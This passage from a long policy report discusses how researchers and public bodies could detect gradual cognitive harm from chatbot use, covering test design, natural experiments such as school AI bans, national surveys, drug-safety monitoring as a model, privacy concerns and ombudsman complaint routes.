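American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977. *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, asks whether anything similar could show that a child's thinking is developing too slowly. It mentions the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the US National Institutes of Health with norms for each age, but leaves open whether those tests would pick up an effect of AI. Without an agreed test, studies measure different things and their results are hard to combine.

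The choice of test matters because a tool can weaken one ability and leave a related one intact. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but eroded the ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A test of manual flying would have shown almost no decline. Similarly, Ines might do well on a test of grammar or vocabulary, because her difficulty was in deciding which point should come first.

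Researchers could test many abilities at once, but each added test makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, which raises z₁ to about 3.02 and nearly doubles the number of people a study needs.

Testers also have to make sure that people take the test without AI. On the ALEKS mathematics platform, unsupervised students did better on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, while supervised students seemed to do worse. Scores on a national test taken at home could therefore rise while people's unaided performance fell.

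### People choose whether to use AI

When the OECD published its latest PISA results in September 2026, its secretary-general reported that students who had AI write assignment text for them scored lower in science, on average, than students who hadn't (Cormann (2026), in *International launch of PISA 2025*). Cormann advised that AI should support students' thinking and not replace it. The advice may be good, but the comparison is poor evidence for it because students who find science hard have more reason to let a chatbot write their homework.

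An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's ability, but 60% of the weaker half of students use it for assignments, compared with 40% of the stronger half. If scores follow a bell curve, users will score about 0.32 SD below non-users. That gap is more than six times the 0.05 SD effect in the earlier example, though AI caused none of it. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not remove it.

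Differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't can also hide harm. If employers mostly give chatbots to staff whose jobs demand strong reasoning, those staff may still outscore everyone else after losing some of their ability. Researchers can adjust for income, education and earlier test scores, but not for traits they never recorded, such as how much someone enjoys hard problems. Testing the same people repeatedly helps more, because each person's earlier score is a baseline. Even then, someone may start using a chatbot heavily because of an illness or a new job that would have changed their scores anyway.

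### Fewer people without AI

The comparison group, people who don't use generative AI, is also shrinking. Margondai and colleagues cite a national survey in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the adoption rate of the personal computer three years after its introduction.

If only one person in ten did not use chatbots, a random sample would have to be about 2.8 times as large as with an even split between users and non-users to detect the same difference. For an effect of 0.05 SD, that means about 35,000 people instead of 12,600. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting more non-users, but people who still avoid chatbots when nearly everyone uses them are probably unusual in other ways. They may be older, distrust technology or do manual work.

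People who avoid chatbots can still be exposed to AI. They may read AI summaries above search results, work from a colleague's AI-written report or have a teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT. Eventually researchers will have to compare heavy users with light ones, and that difference will be smaller than the difference between using AI and never having used it. Test results from before people started using chatbots avoid this problem, but researchers can't collect them afterwards.

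### Other reasons for falling scores

Between 2022 and 2025, average reading scores across 35 OECD countries fell by 14 points and mathematics scores by 9, according to OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Most students sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT's release that November, so anyone looking for signs that chatbots had done harm would find them in these results.

But mathematics scores had already fallen by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, and reading scores had been declining since around 2012. The OECD describes other changes that could have lowered scores, including heavier use of social media, more disruption in class and less reading for pleasure. The share of fourth-grade pupils who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. In most countries, students also reported making less effort on the PISA test, which has no consequences for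 them, so some of the fall may reflect reduced effort.

Even the effect of the pandemic is hard to isolate. Sweden did not close its schools in the spring of 2020, yet its reading scores fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks, and its scores did not change significantly. School closures have known dates and lengths, whereas chatbot use grew gradually and mostly unobserved.

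The pattern of mistakes doesn't show whether chatbots caused the decline. Success rates fell fastest on reading tasks with long texts, as one might expect if students were asking chatbots for summaries or spending more time on short videos and posts. Between 2018 and 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect, the decline was already concentrated in tasks that required careful reading and combining several pieces of information.

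Other changes can also hide a harm. Türkiye's reading score rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2025. Chatbots may have done no harm there, or better schooling may have outweighed any harm they did.

### Models that change during the study

A gradual harm might take years to appear, and by then people would be using a different product. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person needs to do them, has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow about 35-fold during a three-year study. Someone who used a chatbot to correct sentences at the start might use it to research and write whole documents by the end.

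The main international surveys are infrequent. PISA has reported trends every three years or so and examined each subject in detail only every nine or ten, according to OECD's *What is PISA?*. After 2025 it moves to a four-year cycle, K-12 Dive reports. An effect that began just after one round would then go unrecorded for almost four years, and the results would be published later still.

Researchers could make their findings useful for longer by recording how much of a task people hand over to AI, as well as which chatbot they use. A finding about people who let AI plan their arguments could still be informative after the product changes, whereas a finding about "ChatGPT users in 2023" might not be.

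### A small loss in a large population

In an invented example, chatbots lower the reasoning ability of 40% of a country's adults by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) and don't affect the rest. The national average falls by 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04 SD. On a test with an SD of 100 points, the scale the OECD originally set for PISA, that is 4 points.

PISA tests teenagers, but it indicates how precisely a large, careful survey can measure such a change. Its results have two main kinds of error. *Sampling error* arises because a country tests only some of its students. England's figures, for example, come from 5,619 pupils in 183 schools, according to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*. If those pupils had been a simple random sample, the standard error of their average score would be about 1.3 points. The actual error is larger because pupils at the same school tend to get similar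 scores.

The other kind is *linking error*, which arises because old and new scores can never be placed on a common scale exactly. The OECD links them using questions that successive rounds share. To get the standard error of a change, the OECD squares the sampling error of each round and the linking error, adds the three squares and takes the square root. A change has to be at least about 1.96 times this standard error to count as statistically significant.

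The table uses the linking errors between 2015 and 2018 from the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019). The last column assumes a sampling error of 2.5 points in each round, which is typical of a national sample.

| Subject | Linking error | Smallest significant change if every student took the test | Smallest significant change with a normal sample |
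|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3.93 points | 7.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Mathematics | 2.33 points | 4.6 points | 8.3 points |
| Science | 1.51 points | 3.0 points | 7.5 points |

In all three subjects, a normal sample could not reliably distinguish a fall of 4 points from no change. In reading and mathematics, even testing every student in the country would not be enough, because a larger sample does not reduce the linking error. Scotland's reading score fell from 493 to 488 between 2022 and 2025, and the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* describes performance as broadly stable because the change was not statistically significant. That description is fair, but the figures are also compatible with a real fall of 5 points.

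Neither error covers bias from schools that don't take part. Chalkbeat (2026), an education news site, reports that the OECD published the American results with a warning that missing responses from schools might have biased them in an unknown direction.

A fall of 4 points has a larger effect at the bottom of the scale than its size suggests. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.28% of the imaginary country's adults started out more than 2 SD below the average. Among those who lose 0.1 SD, the share below that line rises to 2.87%. Since they make up 40% of adults, the national share rises by 0.4 × 0.59, or about 0.24 percentage points. In a population of 50 million, that is about 120,000 more people below the line.

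Each of these 120,000 people was already close to the line and lost only 0.1 SD, so the change in any one person's thinking is small. The number matters if the line corresponds to something people need to do, such as following the instructions on a medicine. Even with no linking error, two surveys would need about 64,000 people each to detect the rise in the number of people below the line, compared with about 9,800 each to detect the fall in the average.

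The same fall in the average could also result from a much more serious harm. If 4% of adults lost a full SD and everyone else lost nothing, the national average would again fall by 4 points, but about 270,000 more people would drop below the line. A body that published only the average could not tell the two apart.

### Designs that can isolate a cause

Researchers can't randomly assign a country's adults to spend ten years with or without chatbots. They can look for a *natural experiment*, an event outside their control that changes some people's access to AI but not similar people's.

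In a staggered rollout, a large employer might give a chatbot to some offices a year before others. Suppose staff in the early offices average 70 on a writing test without AI before they get the chatbot and 66 a year later, while staff in the waiting offices go from 70 to 69. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a loss of 3 points. Comparing the changes removes the effect of anything that affected all the offices equally, such as a harder test. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such waiting group.

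The method assumes that, without the chatbot, scores in both sets of offices would have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if managers start with the most enthusiastic offices or with those that are struggling. The assumption is much safer if managers choose the order by lottery. Staff who are waiting may also use chatbots on their own phones, which makes the effect look smaller. The comparison ends when the last office gets the chatbot, which may be before a gradual harm has developed.

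A service outage cuts off everyone who depends on one AI service, usually without warning. If its timing is unrelated to users' abilities, their work during the outage shows how they perform without AI. But heavy demand can cause outages, so they may be more common when people are busiest. Many users will also switch to another chatbot or put off the work, so those still working without AI are people whose tasks couldn't wait.

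An outage also shows how much people rely on AI, which is different from how much ability they have lost. Ines's bad morning can't show a loss of skill, because nobody had measured how well she wrote before she had a chatbot. Diaries from knowledge workers who lost access to chatbots, such as those in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), can describe the experience but can't show how skilled the workers were before they used chatbots.

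When almost everyone already has access to AI, it is useful to compare tasks that AI does easily with tasks that are hard for it, as the ALEKS study did with word problems and graph problems. The assumption is that, without AI, performance on both kinds of task would have followed the same trend.

This comparison can go wrong in several ways. As models improve, students may hand over the resistant tasks too, which would shrink the difference between the tasks even as AI use grows. If relying on AI makes people less persistent in general, their work on both kinds of task will suffer, and the comparison will subtract part of the harm it was meant to find. Students might also use the time they save on word problems to practise with graphs, which would exaggerate the relative decline in their work on word problems.

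Bans remove access for longer than an outage and usually have a clear boundary. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It found that the ban had no significant overall effect on how much they produced or how good it was, and that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT.

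The study's result depends on the assumptions that Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as those elsewhere without the ban, and that the ban stopped them from using AI. Some people could get around it with software that disguised their location. The result is reassuring about short-term dependence, but ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began, which left little time for skills to fade.

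### School restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, New York City's public schools adopted a one-year "pause" on students' use of generative AI up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. The district is the largest in the country, according to ABC News' *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026), and the pause covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of its students (Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High-school students can still use AI for limited purposes, such as learning how it works. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

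Researchers could compare the change in New York City's test scores with the change in the rest of New York State, where pupils take the same tests, and do the same for Los Angeles and the rest of California. If pupils in both cities improved relative to the rest of their state, that would be some evidence that using AI at school had been holding them back. The method assumes that, without the restrictions on AI, scores in each city would have changed by as much as scores in the rest of its state.

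The effect of removing chatbots would be hard to isolate in New York because the same rules also keep most children up to second grade from using their own devices in class, limit laptop time from third to eighth grade, and prohibit teachers from using AI to grade work. If scores rise, the reason might be the absence of chatbots, less time on screens or more attentive marking. Researchers could look at schools that already used few devices, where the screen limits would change little, but those schools may differ in other ways.

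It is also uncertain how much the pause will reduce AI use. It has exceptions for assistive technology for disabled pupils and for those learning English, and a few days before term it was still unclear which tools it covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Schools also have little control over what children do at home, where much homework copying presumably happens. Suppose the pause stops one pupil in five from relying on AI and each of those pupils gains 0.1 SD. The average would rise by only 0.02 SD, and detecting that would take about 39,000 pupils per group.

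New York has more than enough pupils for that, but the formula only works if their scores are independent. They aren't, because a new reading curriculum or a bad flu season would affect the whole city at once. If the city's average score normally drifts by 0.03 SD a year relative to the rest of the state, an effect of 0.02 SD will be indistinguishable from that drift, however many children take the test. New York and Los Angeles therefore count as only two cases. Dozens of districts with restrictions starting at different times would be much more informative.

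Researchers also had little time to prepare, because New York released its rules just over a week before the school year began. They can use the state's spring 2026 tests as a baseline, but those tests cover only reading and mathematics for most pupils, and nobody recorded how much each child used AI. The next tests are due in spring 2027, and pupils could have chatbots back in class a few months later unless the city extends the pause.

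## Surveys, cohorts and repeated tests

A public body that wants to measure AI's effect on thinking could build on surveys that governments already pay for. To detect a gradual harm, a survey has to record how much people use AI, test them without it and, ideally, retest the same people later. Most existing programmes do only one or two of these.

| Programme | Run by | Who takes part | How often | Records AI use | Tests people without AI |
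|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | OECD | 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies | About every three years until 2025, now every four; next in 2029 | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, under supervision at school |
| Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) | OECD | 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries | About every ten years | No | Yes, with an interviewer present |
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study | US National Institutes of Health | About 12,000 American children, followed into early adulthood | Yearly visits | Not in its early years, which predate ChatGPT | Yes |
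| Health and Retirement Study | University of Michigan, with federal funding | About 20,000 Americans over 50 | Every two years | Long-running question on internet use | Yes, briefly, and partly by phone or online |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System | US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the states | Over 400,000 American adults | Yearly | Not in its long-running questions | No, it asks people about their own memory |
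| Danish health registers | Danish authorities | The whole population | Continuously | Only if a clinician writes it down | No |

### School and adult skills tests

PISA is the furthest ahead in recording AI use. Cormann compared its sample, in which 760,000 students represent about 33 million, to an opinion poll. The 2025 round asked students how often they used chatbots to summarise a text, research a new topic, draft an assignment or "help me learn". According to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, 14% of students in member countries never or almost never used them for any of these tasks.

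The OECD reports that students who avoided AI for the first three tasks scored about 20 points higher in science than those who used it. Family wealth doesn't explain the gap, because the non-users tended to come from poorer homes. But the pattern doesn't look much like harm from AI either. For summaries and research, students who used a chatbot twice a year or less scored lower than those who used one between once a month and twice a week. Such rare use is very unlikely to lower a student's science score, so the groups must differ in some other way. Comparing countries doesn't help much, since high-scoring school systems vary widely in how much their students use AI.

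PISA also tests different teenagers each time, so it can show that a country's 15-year-olds have changed but not that any of them lost an ability. Its records of how students work may reveal more than their scores. Fast but inaccurate work, which the OECD calls "hasty reading", made up 9% of cases in 2025, almost twice the 2018 share. The pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT both fell between those years, so the rise is a reason to keep measuring but doesn't identify a cause. PISA can also track the weakest students separately. OECD (2026) reports that the share of students who were low performers in all three subjects rose from 16% in 2022 to one in five.

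The 2029 round of PISA will add a test of media and AI literacy, according to Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*. This literacy is different from the ability to work unaided, since a student could become very good at judging a chatbot's answers and still be worse at producing an answer without help.

For adults, the best baseline is PIAAC. Its latest fieldwork ran from September 2022 to August 2023, according to OECD's *PIAAC 2nd Cycle Database*, so it began before ChatGPT's release and ended before most people had used a chatbot much. OECD's *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes how an interviewer asks about the person's education and job, then hands over a tablet with tests of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and stays to supervise. The test has no time limit, and afterwards people say how much effort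 they made. This is about as close as a national survey can get to measuring unaided performance, but it doesn't ask anyone to write a briefing note, and Ines might do well on it.

PIAAC's questions on technology cover activities such as using spreadsheets, banking online and programming. None of those listed in OECD's *The background questionnaire of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* mentions AI, but countries may add a few questions of their own, so a government could cheaply add some about AI.

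The long gaps between rounds are harder to fix. Of the 31 countries, 27 had also taken part in the first survey a decade earlier (OECD, 2024). Eight countries are preparing another round, with the main survey planned for 2028 and the first data due in December 2029, according to the Slovenian Institute for Adult Education's *Meeting of national coordinators and lead partners*. If the others wait another ten years, they will have no new scores until the early 2030s.

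A quicker option would be to retest the people who took the test in 2022 and 2023. Germany retested some of the adults from the first survey a few years later. A country that kept people's contact details and their permission to use them could compare their new scores with their scores from before chatbots became common, which no new study can now obtain.

### Studies that follow the same people

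The ABCD Study already has such scores for children. NIDA, the US drug research institute that leads it, says the study enrolled children at age nine or ten so that researchers could observe them before any drug use or mental illness began. Enrolment ran from 2016 to 2018, so the study happens to have several years of data from before ChatGPT was released.

The ABCD Study's *ABCD Youth Protocol Summary* (2024) lists mental arithmetic, a Stroop task (ignoring a distracting cue) and a delay discounting task (choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later) at the three-year visit. These tasks would detect changes in attention or self-control better than changes in the ability to build an argument. The children came from areas around 21 research sites and are not a random sample of the country.

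Researchers have already used this cohort to study other technologies. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (2025) followed participants' use of social media, phones and video games for four years. It examined how addictive use developed, whereas most earlier work had measured total screen time. A study of chatbots would similarly need to distinguish asking for explanations from copying answers.

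In the Health and Retirement Study, older adults hear a list of ten words, try to recall it, and count down from 100 in sevens. These tests work for finding early signs of dementia, but most healthy middle-aged people find them easy, so they would probably miss the loss of a demanding skill. Some people take the tests by phone or online, where nobody can see whether they write the words down.

A precedent from Norway suggests that repeated testing can reveal a slow decline. The country gives young men a reasoning test when it assesses them for military service. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg published an analysis of the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Younger brothers scored lower than older ones, so the fall wasn't due to a change in which families had children. But the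 analysis appeared about 25 years after the first of the lower-scoring men took the test, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Health surveys and medical records

In the CDC's telephone survey, states can choose to ask people aged 45 and over whether their memory or thinking has worsened in the past year. The survey is cheap and reaches many people, but adults might not notice a decline, just as the students in Bastani's trial did not notice that they had learned less. An increase in reported problems might also mean only that people had read worrying news about AI.

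Medical records are better suited to acute harms, as the Danish search of psychiatric notes showed. Many clinicians evidently hear about chatbot use already, since 39% of American psychologists in a survey cited by JCOTS had patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves. If psychiatric services asked every new patient about chatbots, as they ask about alcohol, researchers could compare patients who used them with patients who didn't. They would also find cases that are now missed because nobody thought to ask.

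### A government body that asks the public

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body better known for testing advanced AI models, has surveyed about 2,000 British adults. JCOTS reports that around a third of them had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Roughly one in 25 said they did so daily. The survey allowed the institute to collect this information without waiting for complaints or asking AI companies for data.

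JCOTS notes that only 14% of adults in Pew's American survey used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The British may be more likely to use them this way, but the UK figure includes anyone who had done so even once in a year, which alone could explain much of the difference. A body that wants to know whether such use is growing has to word the question the same way in every survey.

The survey measured use and did not test anyone's judgement. Someone who talked to a chatbot during a bad week may have felt better for it. To learn about harm, the institute would have to contact the same people again and perhaps, with their permission, someone they live with.

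### How regulators monitor medicines

Medicines regulators long relied mainly on doctors and patients to report side effects. Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs, because they leave out people who took the drug without trouble. In 2007 the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that searches health records for side effects, a method called *active surveillance*. The system is called Sentinel.

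Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers, in a common format. To find out whether people who start one drug go to hospital with bleeding more often than people who start another, the FDA can send every organisation the same program. Each organisation runs it on its own records and returns summary figures, which the FDA combines without having to gather millions of patients' files in one place.

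The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this is useful. After the FDA approved it in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. A search using Sentinel's pilot version found that new users did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. The voluntary reports had been misleading because warfarin's risks were so familiar that doctors had less reason to report them. The search was also too crude. A later, more careful FDA study of older patients found more bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran than with warfarin, but fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain.

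Several parts of this system would transfer to AI. An authority could send its questions to whoever holds the data instead of collecting the data itself. It could also compare new users of one chatbot with new users of another, because these two groups are probably more alike than users and non-users are. That comparison would miss any harm that both products cause equally.

The main gap is that chatbot use has no equivalent of the prescription. An insurer's file shows which drug a patient received, how much and when, along with any later hospital stay. Chatbot use is recorded in a company's logs and the hospital stay in a health system's records, usually with no shared identifier to link them. A dose of chatbot use is also hard to define, and companies keep changing the product without changing its name. Sentinel also depends on diagnosis codes, which exist for psychosis but not for losing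 the ability to structure an argument.

If someone did connect the two sets of records, the method could work for cases like Owen's. Suppose 25 people in 100,000 normally have a first psychotic episode each year. A million users would then have about 250 first episodes a year, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 16, so 300 would stand out. Investigators would still have to find out whether the chatbot had contributed or whether people who were becoming ill had started to use it more. Searching medical records would not help with cases like Ines's.

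### Current proposals

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link three kinds of information: which organisations build AI into their products, how people use those products, and what happens afterwards. It mentions the FDA's monitoring as a precedent. The paper lists figures that a government could request from companies, including the number of users, use by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and minutes of downtime per month. It also notes that Britain's statistics office can already compel businesses to provide certain data under a 2017 law.

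These figures would greatly improve the record of exposure, which is the weakest part of most surveys, but they would be much less useful for measuring effects. If reading scores fell fastest in regions with the most AI use, the cause might be that those regions also have younger populations or more office jobs. Someone would still have to test individuals and know how much each of them used AI. Company figures also leave out people who run openly available models on their own machines.

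The Brookings commentary on children uses the term *cognitive stunting* for what may happen when children rely on AI before they have developed a skill. It distinguishes unrestricted use of general chatbots from narrow use planned by a teacher. It recommends that Congress look into how to define, measure and report cognitive stunting, perhaps building on the ABCD Study or the CDC's milestone checklists for children under five.

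The comparison with growth charts is useful but has two problems. Paediatricians use the charts to find individual children who are unusually small. If AI lowered every child's score by 0.1 SD, hardly any child would look unusual, and only the distribution of scores across thousands of children would reveal the change. The norms also have to stay fixed. Test publishers update theirs every so often, and if they did so after a general decline, the new average would count as normal. When the United States revised its growth charts in 2000, it left out the most recent weight data for children aged six and over so that rising obesity would not shift the standard. A chart for thinking would need norms from before 2023.

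CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* proposes a broader standard, *cognitive integrity*, defined as people's capacity to think for themselves and act on their own goals without outside systems steering them. It recommends that regulators measure effects before anyone is ill, treat harm as a matter of degree, and ask whether a particular design feature contributes to a known risk. Regulators would then not have to prove that a product was the sole cause of a person's depression. But showing that a feature could do harm doesn't show how much harm it does, and autonomy is hard to score. One possible measure, suggested by Shaw and Nave's experiments, is how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers.

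A fourth effort, from outside government, is the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held its first conference at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended. The coalition announced a common programme in *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). In February, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) had announced a coalition with almost the same name, which planned to document risks and help clinicians recognise and treat AI-related conditions.

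Studies that measure different things can't be combined, and a shared agenda could address this. One of the conference's organisers, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, has surveyed more than 2,000 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in one state. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), a blog post, reports that more than half used chatbots and that two to four in every classroom preferred an AI to another child. Repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether that preference is spreading. But a coalition can't compel companies to give it data. Its partners also include campaigners who already call the situation an emergency, which makes it more important for its researchers to publish their methods before they have results.

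### A minimal monitoring programme

A national statistics office could start with a panel of about 10,000 randomly chosen adults. Once a year, an interviewer would visit each of them with a tablet, as in PIAAC, and supervise an hour of tests taken without AI. The tests would cover reading, reasoning and memory, and include a short piece of writing based on several documents, the task Ines found she couldn't do. The people marking the writing would not know which participants use AI.

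Testing the same people repeatedly requires fewer participants, because a person's first score predicts much of the next one. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 4,500 people instead of 12,600. If a tenth of the panel dropped out each year, about 5,900 of 10,000 recruits would remain after five years. People also improve at tests they have taken before, so the office would rotate equivalent questions and add some newcomers every year to see how much of any gain came from practice.

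Software on each panel member's device would log their AI use, so they wouldn't have to remember it. According to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux and colleagues have already collected such data directly from young people's phones and tablets. The panel's software would sort requests into types, such as asking for a finished draft, a correction or an explanation, and send the office only weekly counts. The office would still have to ask members about their use of AI on work computers and AI built into other software.

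Before each round, the office would publish the main score it planned to use, its definitions of heavy and light use, and the differences between people that it would adjust for. Otherwise, analysts could choose among a dozen skills and several definitions of heavy use until they found a decline.

The office would also publish a rule for what counts as a signal. For example, heavy users' scores might have to fall relative to light users' scores by more than the margin of error in two successive rounds. Requiring two rounds would reduce false alarms, since ten yearly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, could produce at least one about 40% of the time. The office would announce an all-clear only if the results ruled out a loss of 0.05 SD or more, and if they showed neither a signal nor an all-clear, it would have to say that it didn't know.

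After a signal, the office would have to publish its results promptly and a named regulator would have to respond. The signal would not be grounds for a fine, because heavy users might have fallen behind for other reasons. To help identify the cause, the office could pay a random selection of willing heavy users to stop using chatbots for two months before the next test. If they did better than the heavy users who carried on, at least part of the loss would be reversible. This would help to distinguish people who are merely out of practice from those with lasting cognitive harm.

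### What the panel would miss

The panel would be almost useless for detecting acute harms. OpenAI found that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, about seven people out of 10,000 would show such signs, and those seven might well not take part. Detecting cases like Owen's would require psychiatric records.

The panel would also miss losses in specialised skills, since 10,000 random adults include very few endoscopists. Children would need a separate study. If AI weakened everyone's thinking equally, for instance because heavy and light users alike read mostly AI-written text, comparing the two groups would show no difference, although the panel's average might fall. The panel would also miss any loss that happened before the first test, unless the office could recruit people whom PIAAC had tested earlier.

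### The privacy objection

Some people will find this programme more alarming than the harm it is meant to detect, because it would let a government office know how well particular citizens think and something about what they ask a chatbot in private. CFG describes a 1983 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court reasoned that people who can't know what information others have about them may hold back from using their freedoms. People who thought the state was reading their chats would also use chatbots differently, which would distort the data.

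The objection is a good reason not to collect conversations, and the panel doesn't need them. Stein and colleagues suggest that monitoring should rely on data that users consent to donate or on methods that keep individuals anonymous. The panel could do both. Members would volunteer and could leave at any time, their messages would stay on their own devices, and one organisation could hold the test scores while another held the usage counts. The law would have to keep both sets of data from employers, insurers and the police. Relying on volunteers would make the results less accurate, because people with the most troubling conversations are probably the least likely to join.

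Linking chatbot logs to medical records is harder to justify because it would involve millions of people who never volunteered, and even summary figures can identify someone when a small town has only one case. A government could reasonably start with the panel and allow such links only to answer a specific question about acute harm, with a court or an independent board approving each search.

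## Complaints, ombudsmen and incident reports

A monitoring panel needs a budget and thousands of volunteers, whereas complaints arrive unprompted and several public bodies already collect them. But people rarely complain about a chatbot unless they have noticed a problem and decided that the chatbot caused it. Owen's wife has done both, but Ines has had one bad morning, which few people would think to report.

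### From complaint to recommendation

The European Ombudsman investigates *maladministration* in European Union institutions. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *The European Ombudsman*, this means that an institution has broken the law, ignored the principles of good administration or violated human rights. Unnecessary delay and failure to reply both count.

Suppose Owen's wife lives in the EU, wrote to the European Commission about the chatbot and never got an answer. The European Ombudsman's *How we work* describes what would happen if she complained. Staff would first check that she had tried to settle the matter with the Commission, that the events were no more than two years old and that no court was dealing with them. If they opened an inquiry, the ombudsman could question the Commission, meet its officials and inspect its documents. In a simple case, the ombudsman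 would propose a solution, such as a proper reply. If the Commission refused and the ombudsman found maladministration, she could make a formal recommendation, and the Commission would have three months to respond. The ombudsman would then close the case with a non-binding decision setting out her findings.

Institutions usually cooperate anyway. The European Ombudsman reports that in 2025 they followed 89% of the solutions it proposed during inquiries and 78% of the suggestions it made when inquiries closed. Most of those cases were about matters like access to documents and late replies, so the figures are a poor guide to how the Commission would respond if the ombudsman told it to start looking for harm to people's thinking.

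The ombudsman can also open an inquiry on her own initiative. A *strategic inquiry* examines a problem that may affect a whole institution or several. A *strategic initiative* is less formal and may consist only of a letter and a reply. Because nobody has to complain first, this power suits gradual harms better than the ordinary procedure does. For example, the ombudsman could ask the *AI Office*, the Commission unit that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, what it has done to find out whether chatbots weaken people's skills.

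The European Ombudsman rarely opens inquiries on her own initiative. According to her office's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 480 of the 492 inquiries opened in 2025 followed ordinary complaints. Another 11 were own-initiative inquiries of a kind the office can open when a complainant lives outside the EU. Only one was a strategic inquiry, into officials who leave EU agencies for private-sector jobs.

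### The European Ombudsman's AI cases

In December 2024, the European Ombudsman finished looking into how the European Commission uses AI to analyse public feedback, spot possible breaches of competition law and handle complaints. In *Ombudsman makes suggestions to help ensure accountability in Commission's use of AI*, the office suggested that officials who oversee AI learn how to check its output, and that internal procedures encourage them to depart from the AI's suggestions in specific situations. These are sensible protections against automation bias. But the ombudsman relied on information from the Commission, and nobody tested whether officials who used AI had become worse at judging cases without it.

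The office has since opened other AI cases. In July 2025, a campaign group complained that the bodies writing Europe's technical standards for AI did not have to reveal who was working on them. Anjinho (2025), the current ombudsman, sent the Commission a list of questions and gave it a month to produce documents for inspection. The case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026) shows that she closed the case on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint, and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) describes another inquiry, which began after a Polish company complained. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports a third, about possible gaps between the AI Act and a code of practice for AI companies,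 including on how they report energy use. All three cases concern how officials do their jobs rather than how chatbots affect their users.

In a case about the social network X, the European Ombudsman came closer to scrutinising a private company. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. A journalist asked the Commission for X's assessment, and the Commission refused without examining whether it could release any of it. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the ombudsman ruled against the Commission in May 2026, 20 months after opening the inquiry. By then X had published a redacted version. Someone could use the same route to seek a chatbot company's risk assessment if the Commission held one, but the ombudsman could only recommend its release.

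### National ombudsmen

Most national ombudsmen oversee only ministries, councils and other public bodies, so they can't investigate a private company's chatbot. But they could investigate a state school that made pupils use one, or a benefits office that let one answer claimants' questions.

Within those limits, an ombudsman can uncover serious harm. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly when it stopped their childcare benefit during a fraud investigation. He recommended compensation, but the families waited more than two years for it. It later emerged that tens of thousands of parents had suffered similar treatment, and that the authority had also used a self-learning risk model to choose which claims to check. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Dutch ombudsman has since published guidance, *The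 citizen is not a dataset*, which the European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative concerning the impact of artificial intelligence* cites as an example for other countries.

The Dutch families had letters with dates and sums of money on them, so they knew that something had happened and who had done it. Investigators could work back from those letters to the cause, but Ines has received no such letter.

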